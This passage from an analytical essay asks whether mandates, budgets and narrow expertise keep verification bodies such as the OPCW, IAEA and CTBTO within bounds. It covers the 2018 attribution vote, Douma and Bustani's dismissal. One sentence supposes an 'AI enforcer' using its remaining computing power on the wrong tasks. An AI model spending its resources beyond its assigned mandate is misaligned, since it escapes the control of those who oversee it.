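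Russia, Syria and Iran called the reports biased. Russia vetoed an extension of the joint mechanism in October 2017 and again in November, when the mechanism's mandate ran out. Meier (2018), in *Chemical Weapons Attacks*, adds that Western governments had in turn refused to support Russian proposals for an investigative body that could also work outside Syria.

The joint mechanism drew its authority from the Security Council, so it did not enlarge the OPCW's own mandate. It did, however, set a useful precedent for those who wanted a broader one. The United States argued in 2018 that since the OPCW had done such work for the joint mechanism, it could presumably do it alone.

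### How 82 votes out of 193 were enough

Britain and ten other countries asked for a special session on 29 May 2018. Members saw a first draft of the British proposal on 13 June and a heavily revised one on 22 June, four days before the session opened. The final text, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), grants two new powers. Paragraph 10 requires the Technical Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria where the Fact-Finding Mission has found that use was at least likely and the joint mechanism has not already reported. Paragraph 20 grants a weaker power that applies everywhere else. It allows the Director-General to provide experts to help identify those responsible when a state investigating an attack on its own territory asks for help.

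If the Conference cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, the chair must delay the vote for 24 hours and keep trying. The decision then needs the votes of two-thirds of the members "present and voting", and more than half the membership must attend.

OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records 152 countries at the meeting, of which 82 voted for the British draft, 24 voted against and 26 abstained. Abstentions do not count as votes under the rules, so the draft needed two-thirds of 106 votes, or 71. Had abstentions counted, it would have needed 88 and failed. Russia complained that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision, which was true but did not affect whether it passed.

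A proposal in the Executive Council needs the votes of 28 of the 41 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. *Chemical weapons*, McLeish's chapter in a yearbook on arms control, reports that a budget with money for the new task fell one vote short in the Council in October 2018, with 27 votes for, 5 against and 8 abstentions. The full Conference passed it a month later by 99 to 27. A Russian and Chinese proposal to send the June decision to a working group first had already failed by 82 to 30.

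According to Meier, members had never changed OPCW procedures as radically by majority vote as they did in 2018. They normally decide by consensus, which in practice lets a determined minority hold up almost anything, although the rules have always allowed the majority to outvote it.

### Did the members have the power?

In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), Russia's chief delegate denied that the OPCW had stayed within its mandate. He argued that no OPCW organ had a mandate to assign blame, and that only an amendment to the Convention could create one. He also claimed that attribution is part of the Security Council's exclusive power to coerce states. Russia could have blocked such a mandate alone by either route, because a single negative vote defeats an amendment and Russia has a veto in the Security Council.

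India's objections deserve more attention, since India had much less at stake in Syria. Its delegation said in *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (Indian Embassy in the Netherlands, 2018) that the Convention carefully balances the member states' bodies and the secretariat, and that the decision would give one individual, the Director-General, "unprecedented and unchecked powers" and make the investigator a judge as well. India also thought the sponsors had not consulted widely enough for a change of this size.

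*The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (Orakhelashvili, 2020) makes the fullest legal case against the decision. Orakhelashvili argues that an organisation has only the powers its members delegated to it. Anything it does beyond them is invalid (*ultra vires*), even if the vote was conducted correctly. He accepts that an organisation may do things its treaty never mentions, provided they are of the same general kind as tasks the treaty does authorise. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in 1962, when it accepted UN peacekeeping although the UN Charter does not mention it. But he thinks attribution fails this test, because verification concerns whether a state has told the truth about the weapons it possesses, while attribution concerns how a state behaved in a particular conflict.

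His second argument is that the Secretariat is the wrong organ to investigate. Its role under the treaty is to assist, advise and pass unresolved doubts to the Executive Council. He concedes that the Conference might conceivably have set up its own investigating body, but does not accept that it could give the Secretariat what he calls a blank cheque. He is more moderate than Russia on the Security Council's role. He says that naming a culprit is not enforcement, so the Security Council has no monopoly on it, but that it would probably achieve little without the Security Council's power to compel cooperation. He concludes that members need not cooperate with the investigators, accept their findings or treat the costs as valid expenses.

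Defenders can appeal to the doctrine of implied powers, which the International Court applied to the UN in 1949. It holds that an organisation has the powers it needs to perform its duties, even if its founding treaty does not spell them out. The OPCW has to review compliance with a ban on using chemical weapons, and it can hardly do that if it may never ask who used them. Üzümcü made a political version of this argument when he told the special session that investigations were essential to the Convention's credibility. But the OPCW had managed without this power for 21 years, so it is hard to call it strictly necessary. Nearly any power can also seem implied if an organisation's purpose is described broadly enough.

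The defence is stronger when it relies on the treaty's text, and the decision's preamble cites many of the relevant provisions. Article VIII says the Secretariat shall also carry out functions "delegated to it by the Conference". Orakhelashvili quotes this clause but gives it little weight. The Convention's Verification Annex also has a part on investigating alleged use, and paragraph 26 of that part requires inspectors to report any information they come across that might help to identify the origin of the weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that verification is only about possession. The drafters of the 2018 decision evidently had the paragraph in mind, because they told the Secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting everything relevant to the weapons' "origin".

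Noting an impurity that points to a particular factory is still some way from naming the military unit that dropped the bomb, but I think the defenders have the better case on the text. The blank-cheque complaint also looks weak now, since the Conference voted openly on the funding and the investigators report to the Council. India's complaint about haste seems fair. No court has ruled on any of this. The Conference or the Council may ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion with the UN General Assembly's permission, but the objectors would need to win a vote first.

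### The Director-General's part

Üzümcü spoke publicly about the OPCW's role in attribution before the members decided. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that in May he said in London that there might be "good reasons" to clarify that role. In June he told an audience in Washington that the lack of attribution was a "major gap". He then opened the special session by warning that chemical weapons could return if their users escaped accountability.

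The members expanded the mandate, with the secretariat's encouragement. A French-led group of 34 countries called for the session on 18 May, and Britain wrote the draft. The Director-General campaigned for the larger mandate, as critics of international bureaucracies would expect, but the pressure did not start with him. He also sought the members' approval before using the new power, whereas with the Fact-Finding Mission he had more or less acted first and asked afterwards. Supporters of the expansion would say that the head of a verification body ought to tell governments when he sees a gap in the system. He gained little personally, since his second term ended four weeks after the vote.

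### The Investigation and Identification Team

The new team began work in June 2019. It reports to the Director-General, and the Secretariat sends its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. It must also share its evidence with the UN body that prepares files for prosecutions over Syria.

OPCW (2026), the team's fifth report, shows how far the team's task goes beyond that of the Fact-Finding Mission. Both examined the attack on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that somebody used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon. The team identified the type of helicopter that dropped the cylinder, the airbase it had left and the force that controlled it, a Syrian unit called the Tiger Forces. The published version blacks out the commander's name. The cylinder hit a cave system near a hospital, and the team identified 35 people injured by the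 gas.

To reach their conclusion, investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. They measured the cylinder, which the OPCW had kept since 2017. Laboratories examined the pattern of chloride in its rust and how much zinc its brass valve had lost. The team used results like these to test whether somebody could have staged the scene.

The standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe. UN commissions of inquiry use the same standard, which is well below what a criminal court would require. The team cannot compel anyone to give evidence. Assad's government never cooperated with it, and investigators first entered the country for an inquiry after he fled in December 2024.

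| Report | Attack | Whom the team named |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Syrian air force |

The team establishes facts but has no formal authority to make a final finding that a state broke the Convention. That authority still belongs to the members, who have used it. After the team's first report, the Executive Council voted to condemn Syria, as HSToday reported, and in 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights. This division of roles answers only part of India's worry about an investigator who is also the judge, because the Council adopted the team's conclusion and reasoned that a state which had used chemical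 weapons must, "by direct implication", have failed to declare them all. Once the secretariat has attributed an attack to a state, the members have little left to decide except how to respond.

### The dispute over Douma

The worst dispute over the OPCW's findings concerns an attack that killed dozens of people in the town of Douma on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, before any inspector had reported. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine.

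Then documents began to leak. In an engineering assessment, OPCW inspector Ian Henderson judged that two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. A second inspector had protested in 2018 that managers were making misleading edits to an early draft. Other papers showed that toxicologists consulted by the mission had doubted whether chlorine could explain how the victims looked. Russia and Syria emphasized these documents, but so did some Western critics and José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, whom the United States had forced out in 2002. They believed that managers had suppressed dissent to protect the case for the air strikes, and they wanted the OPCW to give the inspectors a hearing.

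Fernando Arias, who succeeded Üzümcü, rejected the charge. An internal inquiry reported in 2020 that Henderson had never belonged to the mission and that the other inspector had left before it did most of its analysis. Henderson's supporters answered that he had been to Douma and examined the cylinders. In 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team, using outside experts, concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people it could name. It considered and rejected the staging theory. The later, more thorough investigation seems to me the better guide to what happened, but it has not persuaded the critics, who do not trust the OPCW.

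Arias said that Henderson's assessment pointed towards attribution, which the Fact-Finding Mission was not allowed to consider, so he had redirected it to the new team. That was a defensible reading of the rules. But the mission's own report had included engineers' calculations of how the cylinders came to damage the buildings, so the permitted question was hard to separate from the forbidden one. The narrow mandate gave managers a respectable reason to set aside a dissenting analysis, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was the real reason.

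### Ukraine asks for a name

The OPCW's power to identify who used chemical weapons in Syria does not extend to Ukraine, where both sides accuse each other of using tear gas. The Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. The OPCW has confirmed that tear gas was present on the battlefield several times since 2024, without blaming anyone.

On 17 November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of one incident near the village of Illinka in September 2024. It found that a Russian drone had dropped a gas grenade on Ukrainian soldiers, and it relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). Two OPCW-approved laboratories found the tear gas CS in the samples. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* adds that investigators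 traced the grenade to a Russian state factory. Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 such cases. Russia denies using banned munitions, and its envoy said the report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*).

The Technical Secretariat gave expert help and confirmed that Ukraine's procedures met its standards. This finding covers how Ukraine handled the evidence and leaves the question of guilt to Ukraine. But on 25 November, 34 countries and the EU asked for the perpetrators to be identified "through the mechanisms of the OPCW", according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Britain called for the OPCW to identify them independently, and Ukraine asked OPCW members to set up a mechanism for doing so.

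A new decision may not be necessary. Paragraph 20 already lets the Director-General supply experts to help identify perpetrators when the state concerned asks. But it covers only technical expertise for a national investigation, which falls short of an OPCW team publishing its own verdict on Russia. A cautious Director-General would want another vote before going that far. Russia's position has become hard to follow. In 2018 it told the OPCW that only the Security Council could attribute attacks, but in September 2026 the head of Rosatom asked the IAEA to attribute attacks at Zaporizhzhia.

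### Is this restraint?

The OPCW's staff have mostly kept to the tasks they had at the time, though the way the Fact-Finding Mission began is a partial exception. For four years the mission reported on attacks without naming the attacker, even though many governments would have welcomed a name, and the secretariat has so far done the same in Ukraine.

In 2018 the OPCW's mandate expanded from finding violations to naming violators. The expansion was authorised, unless one accepts Orakhelashvili's argument. People cite the OPCW as an institution that kept to technical work, but this is truer of its staff than of its mandate. Its members decided that purely technical findings were no longer enough, and the voting rule let 82 of them change the mandate for all 193. A state that joined in 1997 because inspectors would never accuse it of an attack could not hold the others to that understanding,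 and its only recourse was to leave.

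## Does control of the budget keep a verification body in bounds?

The countries that lost the 2018 vote on naming attackers in Syria could still refuse to pay for the work. In January 2019 Russia's envoy to the OPCW announced that his country would not contribute to a special fund for the new investigators. The fund was to use money left over from the 2016 budget. According to Topky's *Rusko hrozí, že nezaplatí celý príspevok do rozpočtu OPCW na rok 2019*, Russia wanted its share of that surplus back and threatened to deduct it from its 2019 dues. Almost five years later, Russia's foreign ministry confirmed that the country was still withholding the part of its dues meant for the team, according to Sputnik's *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023).

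This made almost no difference, because Russia's part of the team's funding was at most €60,000. The 2019 budget contained €2 million to €2.5 million for the team, according to Gulf Times, and Russia's dues were about 2.4 percent of the total. The United States' share is roughly ten times as large. When it held back most of its dues in 2026, the OPCW had to pause its operations, including work that nobody considers outside its mandate.

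A verification body's budget limits how much it can do. Whether the budget also keeps the body within its mandate depends on who withholds money and what the secretariat then has to cut.

### Members vote together but pay separately

At the IAEA, the Director General drafts the budget, and a committee of the Board examines it. The Board then submits it to the General Conference, which can approve it or send it back with recommendations but cannot write its own. At the OPCW, the Director-General's draft goes through the Executive Council to the full Conference. If members of either conference cannot agree on a budget, it needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass.

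Member states nearly always agree on the budget. The OPCW had never voted on one until November 2018, when Russia and Iran insisted on a vote because it funded the attribution team, whose work they considered illegal. They lost. They tried again a year later, but the Conference passed the budget, including money for the team, by 106 votes to 19, according to Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje*.

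A budget vote lets members refuse money for a single activity if it costs enough to notice. The OPCW's attribution team took about 3 percent of the 2019 budget, although it was one of the biggest changes to the organization's role since 1997. A report that identifies the air force responsible need not cost much more than one that identifies only the gas. An inspectorate could therefore start making a new kind of finding without asking for a new budget line.

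Once members approve a budget, each owes a share. Both organisations set these shares by adapting the UN's scale, which depends mainly on national income, with reductions for poor countries and a 22 percent ceiling for any one member. Under the IAEA's financial rules, members must pay their dues within 30 days of the Director General's request or on the first day of the financial year, whichever is later.

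Many governments pay their dues late, and the penalty is mild. A member loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' dues. With a 2026 share of €17 million, the United States could owe the OPCW almost €34 million, about 40 percent of a year's budget, and still vote on the budget. John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA Directors General, and John Carlson argue in *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (The Korea Times) that the equivalent rule at the IAEA has so far been enough to deter prolonged default. But an agency can run out of cash well within two years.

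### Zero growth

The IAEA's budget has also had a ceiling for most of the past four decades. From the 1960s, the main Western contributors to international organisations, known as the Geneva Group, consulted each other about holding down costs. In the 1980s, according to Tilemann and Carlson, the group began to impose zero real growth, which lets a budget rise only with inflation. This later became zero nominal growth, which freezes the cash figure. If inflation runs at 3 percent a year, five years of zero nominal growth cut what a budget can buy by about 14 percent.

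Members made some exceptions, usually small. In 2009 Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, asked for a real budget increase of 11 percent and got 2.7 percent.

A tight budget did not stop the IAEA's mandate from growing. While the cap was in force, members told inspectors to look for undeclared material after 1991 and approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. They did not increase funding in proportion to the added work, and the secretariat looked for ways to save effort, partly through the state-level concept. The cap therefore probably helped cause the 2012 dispute over whether the secretariat was overreaching.

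Many members dislike zero-growth budgets but accept them. In the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), member governments warned that repeated zero nominal growth budgets meant real cuts and would not be sustainable, but agreed to support the draft for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus". When everyone wants consensus, the large payer that wants the smallest budget has an advantage.

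Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that safeguards take most of the IAEA's regular budget, so that help with peaceful nuclear technology has to depend on voluntary contributions. "Most" looks like an exaggeration, since verification took well under half of the 2020 budget. Still, under a fixed ceiling, any extra money for inspectors has to come out of the agency's other work, and many developing countries joined for that other work.

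### Two agencies run short of cash

A cap limits what members promise to pay. In 2026 both organisations got into trouble because members had not paid even that.

In September 2023 IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned that the agency might have to stop work within a month because about €220 million in dues was unpaid, according to *AIEA și-ar putea întrerupe activitatea din cauza lipsei fondurilor* (2023). He said the last comparable case was in 1995. The agency kept operating, but members continued to pay late. By May 2026 unpaid dues stood at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the assessment for 2025. *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) called the increase unprecedented. In June Grossi told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid for the year, including some with the largest shares, according to the European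 Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The United States and China, whose dues together make up 45 percent of the budget, have both been paying late.

The agency did not shut down in mid-August. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September and that the Board met in November. Presumably enough late payments arrived, or the secretariat put off enough spending, to keep the agency open. But Tilemann and Carlson still described the crisis as ongoing when members gathered in Vienna in September. The secretariat wants to raise its cash reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, which would have covered about a quarter of the arrears reported in May.

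The OPCW fared worse, having received less than 65 percent of its 2026 dues by October, according to Life.ru's *ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн* (2026). On 23 November Sabrina Dallafior, Director-General since July, told members that a quarter of the €83 million annual budget was missing, according to Deutsch's Reuters report, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). TASS (2026) gives the shortfall as about €20 million. Dallafior had told every division of the secretariat to pause operational work from 1 December and revise its 2027 plans. She added that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January if the arrears did not arrive very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

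Most of the shortfall was unpaid American dues. As of October the United States had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million share, the weapons expert Greg Koblentz said in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). If it paid nothing more before Dallafior spoke, it still owed €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the €20 million shortfall, and other members owed the remaining €6.4 million. The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve, which would have covered the other members' arrears if the United States had paid in full.

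The American government has not publicly asked the OPCW to give up any particular activity. Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026) reports that the State Department said it supported the organisation's mission but wanted it to use its budget as efficiently as possible. HeadTopics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has also left many of its dues to UN bodies unpaid since 2025, and that the president calls the UN wasteful. Whatever the real motive, a secretariat could not tell from this what it would have to stop doing to get its money.

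### What a shortage cuts

If a government did withhold its dues to stop mission creep, the secretariat would still decide which work to cut, and it could keep the disputed project and cancel routine inspections. Nothing suggests that the OPCW did this in 2026, but the cuts still fell on undisputed work. The December pause affected deployments to Syria, where inspectors were preparing to destroy weapons they had found after Bashar al-Assad's fall, a task central to the purpose of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

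Russia has withheld only the money for the disputed team, but dues go into a common budget, so the secretariat can still pay the team with other members' dues. Limiting an AI enforcer's computing power would run into a similar problem, since the system might use what was left on the wrong tasks.

| Financial tool | Who can use it | Can it stop one activity? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget vote | Two-thirds of members voting | Yes, if the activity has its own cost | OPCW members funded the attribution team in 2018 and 2019 |
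| Growth cap | In practice, the large payers | No | IAEA since the 1980s |
| Withholding dues in general | Any member, though it matters only if the member is large | No | United States and the OPCW, 2026 |
| Withholding dues for one activity | Any member | Only if the money cannot come from elsewhere | Russia and the attribution team |
| Voluntary gift | Any donor | No, but it can keep one going | Germany and Spain, November 2026 |

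Gifts do attach money to particular work, but the donor chooses the work. In November 2026 Germany gave the OPCW €1.4 million and Spain gave €350,000. Both sums went to trust funds for specific purposes, such as missions in Syria and training, and could not cover the shortfall in the general budget, according to Elbalad News' *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب* (2026). The gifts could not fully protect the chosen work either, because projects that rely partly on gifts also need staff and equipment from the regular budget, and Dallafior's pause covered those projects too.

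The IAEA came to rely on gifts partly because its budget was held to zero growth. According to Tilemann and Carlson, some governments that insisted on a frozen budget paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. The United States has long been a major donor, and China has become a significant one. A gift buys a government more influence than the same sum in dues, because the government can pick the project. The work might be proper, and the EU's complaint about nuclear security work is only that it depends too much on gifts. But a donor could also sustain a project that would have lost a budget vote.

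The IAEA is supposed to pay for inspections out of its regular budget, so that no government can buy an inspection of a rival. This protects it only partly, since the agency appealed for donations to help it monitor Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, depended heavily on staff whom governments lent to it and paid.

### The removal of José Bustani

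In 2002 the United States used both financial pressure and the members' power to choose the OPCW's Director-General. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had held the post since the OPCW opened in 1997. Members had re-elected him unanimously in May 2000, a year early, for a second term ending in May 2005.

By 2001 the OPCW was so short of money that it had to cut back inspections. This was partly because countries with chemical weapons, including the United States, were slow to reimburse it for inspecting their stocks. American officials blamed Bustani. They accused him of mismanagement, a confrontational style, and advocating inappropriate roles for the organisation, which comes close to a charge of mission creep.

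Bustani had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the Convention. Membership would have given OPCW inspectors access to the country while the American government was building a case for war. He has maintained ever since that this was why Washington wanted him out. John Bolton, the American official who led the campaign to remove him, said that Bustani was simply bad at his job. The OPCW's finances were in poor shape, so the charge of mismanagement had some basis. But members wanted every country to join the Convention, and recruiting Iraq was well within a Director-General's duties.

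The United States asked Bustani to resign and asked Brazil to withdraw him, without success. In March 2002 it put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council. The motion needed 28 votes but got 17, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of the full Conference, where abstentions do not count. By Bustani's account, delegates heard that the United States, which owed 22 percent of the budget, would stop paying if he stayed. On 22 April, 48 countries voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. The 48 votes were far more than two-thirds of those cast, but came from only a third of the 145 members.

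The Convention sets out how to appoint a Director-General but does not mention dismissing one. Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for the OPCW and many other international bodies. The OPCW replied that he was not an ordinary staff member and that the tribunal could not review a political decision by the Conference. The tribunal rejected both arguments in Judgment 2232 in July 2003. It held that member states may not end a fixed term whenever they lose confidence in an official, because this would leave international civil servants open to political pressure, and their independence protects the organisation as well as them. It also found that the reasons for the dismissal were vague and that Bustani had been denied the procedural protections he was due. It set the decision aside and awarded him his pay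 for the rest of the term, less anything he earned elsewhere, plus €50,000 for moral injury.

José Bustani did not get his job back. By the time of the judgment, his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had been in office for almost a year. The OPCW had to pay the damages, rather than the government that had led the campaign against Bustani. The judgment could give a later Director-General some reassurance, but it would not keep him in office.

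Formally, the members dismissed Bustani by a vote under their own rules. But most of the countries present had either refused to support the motion or feared for the organisation's finances if it failed, and many probably did both, so the vote did not show control by all the members. A majority that rejects a new task at a budget vote is deciding what the mandate should be, whereas a single government that threatens to stop paying can get its way on any subject, including the removal of a Director-General who was carrying out the mandate.

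Such pressure does not always work. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei at the IAEA, found almost no support on the Board, and gave up. Officials who want larger mandates do not always face this pressure, either. Ahmet Üzümcü argued openly in 2018 that the OPCW should be able to name attackers, and the United States, which wanted the same thing, did not try to remove him.

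Grossi's position in 2026 was more delicate because the IAEA was short of cash, with its largest contributors late in paying, and he was a candidate for UN Secretary-General, a post for which the United States can veto any candidate. In Washington in August, he said of the American decision to withhold or delay money for the UN, "I don't find it illogical", according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. He added that members have an obligation to pay their dues. He may well have meant all of it, but he also had strong reasons to be tactful that were unrelated to keeping the IAEA within its mandate.

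## Does narrow expertise keep a verification body in bounds?

The skills of a secretariat's staff might restrain it more selectively than a shortage of money, which makes it do less of everything. An organisation of nuclear engineers and chemists is poorly equipped to pronounce on human rights or on whether a president is lying. Its methods also produce results that leave little room for opinion, such as a weight with a margin of error. If narrow expertise explained the restraint of the IAEA and the OPCW, that would be good news, because it would work even when nobody was watching.

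### Counting plutonium

The core of safeguards is nuclear material accountancy. A plant's operator divides the site into zones called material balance areas, measures whatever enters or leaves each one, and keeps books on it. From time to time the operator also measures everything in the zone and compares the result with the books. The gap is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

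Governments send the IAEA accounts of their nuclear material, and its inspectors check them. At most reactors, inspectors mostly count, since fuel comes in whole assemblies. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, no measurement is exact and some material sticks in the pipes, so the recorded and measured amounts almost never match. Inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain the difference.

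Suppose a plant opens the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. The books show 220 kg, but staff can find only 217. If the total error in the calculation has a standard deviation of 2 kg, a gap of at least 3 kg in either direction would occur by chance about once in seven or eight balances. If the standard deviation is half a kilogram, chance is not a plausible explanation.

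The method becomes less useful as plants get bigger. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kg. That is ten significant quantities, the IAEA's unit for roughly a bomb's worth of material. Inspectors can ask for more frequent balances, but they also rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has touched the material between visits.

The model safeguards agreement also prescribes the form of the result. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, the agency must send the state a statement of its technical conclusions for each zone, including how much material was unaccounted for over the period. The statement has no place for an inspector's private opinion that the government wants a bomb.

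### What a broken seal means

The anthropologist Anna Weichselbraun, in *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* (2019), followed the metal seals that inspectors attach to vaults and equipment, about 22,000 a year. A technician drops molten solder into the cap of each seal and scratches it as it hardens, and a colleague photographs the pattern. The inspector threads a wire through the seal and around a door handle, knots it and snaps on the cap. When the seal comes back to Vienna, perhaps years later, technicians cut it open and compare the scratches with the photograph. The metal costs about $3, but handling can bring the total to $40. The agency's technicians trust the design because they know of nobody who has beaten it, but outside experts reply that successful tampering would, by definition, go unnoticed.

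If a seal comes back damaged, the inspector checks the camera footage and asks the operator what happened. If the seal guarded a large amount of nuclear material, she arranges to go back and recount it. She doesn't learn from these steps why somebody broke the seal.

Iran removed seals in 2004 and again in 2005. The first time, the IAEA reported that it could no longer monitor the centrifuge work effectively, and the outside world took little notice. The second time, at a uranium-conversion plant, monitoring continued without difficulty, but the Board held an emergency meeting and a month later found Iran in non-compliance. In between, Iran had agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend this work while they negotiated, so diplomats took the second removal as a broken promise. The removal that did more damage to safeguards had the smaller political effect, which suggests the Board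 was judging something the technicians had not measured.

### Ten bombs' worth?

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent in mid-June 2025, when Israel began bombing the country's nuclear sites. At 60 percent enrichment, that amount contains about 264.5 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran had between ten and eleven.

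The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses during manufacture, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. A bomb might take more or less than a significant quantity, depending on the designer's skill, so ten significant quantities do not necessarily equal ten bombs.

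Iran's stock was also in the form of a uranium compound used for enrichment. Weapon-makers would probably want to enrich it further, and would then have to turn it into metal. According to the glossary, converting pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into metal bomb parts takes an estimated one to three weeks, assuming that all the necessary plants exist, people have practised the process, and the rest of the bomb is ready. The calculation doesn't show whether Iran met those conditions, whether it intended to build a weapon, or where the uranium is now.

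The IAEA's threshold is partly a political choice. George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the U.S. Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. He estimates that if the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is short of money, so any change would make its members argue about the cost. The threshold does constrain inspectors, who cannot adjust it to suit a particular country, but it partly reflects what governments will pay for.

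### Chemicals and trade secrets

Governments also limited what inspectors may learn incidentally. The IAEA's model agreement requires the agency to avoid "undue interference" in peaceful nuclear work and to protect commercial and industrial secrets, as the Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) teaching slides stress. Chemical companies had more to worry about, because a sample from a production line could reveal a valuable recipe.

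The OPCW's inspectors start from three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Companies report what they make or use above certain amounts, and inspectors check those reports.

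Inspectors can run their portable analysers in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the Convention and displays only the matches. An inspectorate that used only this mode could hardly start reporting ordinary pollution, because it would have no data on it.

If a sample leaves the site for analysis, the OPCW splits it between at least two designated laboratories. These are mostly national laboratories that have passed the OPCW's regular tests, which a laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that is not there. The OPCW also sends control samples, so a chemist does not know which vial came from the site. These safeguards would make it hard for one government, or for the secretariat, to arrange a false result.

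A verification body's findings can be very narrow. In 2018 somebody used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in the English city of Salisbury. Laboratories designated by the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison and found it very pure. The OPCW's public summary did not say who had made it; Britain blamed Russia on its own authority.

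But technical methods can change, and so can the lists of controlled chemicals. None of the schedules includes chlorine, the gas used in many of the Syrian attacks, because it has so many ordinary uses. Chlorine also disperses quickly, so chemists looked for traces of its reactions with wood and metal instead. The lack of a ready-made test slowed the OPCW but did not stop it from investigating the attacks. After the Salisbury attack, members agreed in 2019 to add the family of nerve agents involved to Schedule 1.

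### Data without a verdict

The strictest separation between measurement and judgment is at the CTBTO, another organisation in Vienna. It is the preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions. The treaty is not yet in force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, but the commission already runs the monitoring network. About 300 stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, or test the air for radioactive particles and gases.

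Staff at the CTBTO's data centre combine these signals to work out where and when something happened and how large it was. They can filter out events that look natural, such as very deep earthquakes. Member states can access the raw data as well as the centre's bulletins, and under the treaty they make the final judgment about the nature of an event.

In September 2017 the network recorded a large shock at North Korea's test site. The CTBTO reported an unusual seismic event, which governments called a nuclear test. In 2013, a station in Japan detected radioactive xenon nearly two months after an earlier North Korean test. The CTBTO said only that this was consistent with the explosion North Korea had already announced.

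Sharing the raw data protects governments against a secretariat that exaggerates or keeps quiet, because their own scientists can redo the analysis. Countries without such scientists get much less protection. The arrangement also hasn't faced a hard case yet. North Korea announced its nuclear tests, and the CTBTO has never had to handle a disputed explosion under a treaty in force.

Even the CTBTO's subject matter has widened, because instruments that detect a bomb also detect much else. Since 2006 it has supplied data to tsunami warning centres with its members' approval. It tracked radioactivity from the Fukushima accident in 2011, and in 2017 its underwater microphones helped to locate a lost Argentine submarine. Few people would object to any of this, but it shows that a body can limit itself strictly to measurement and still expand the range of what it measures.

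### From accountants to detectives

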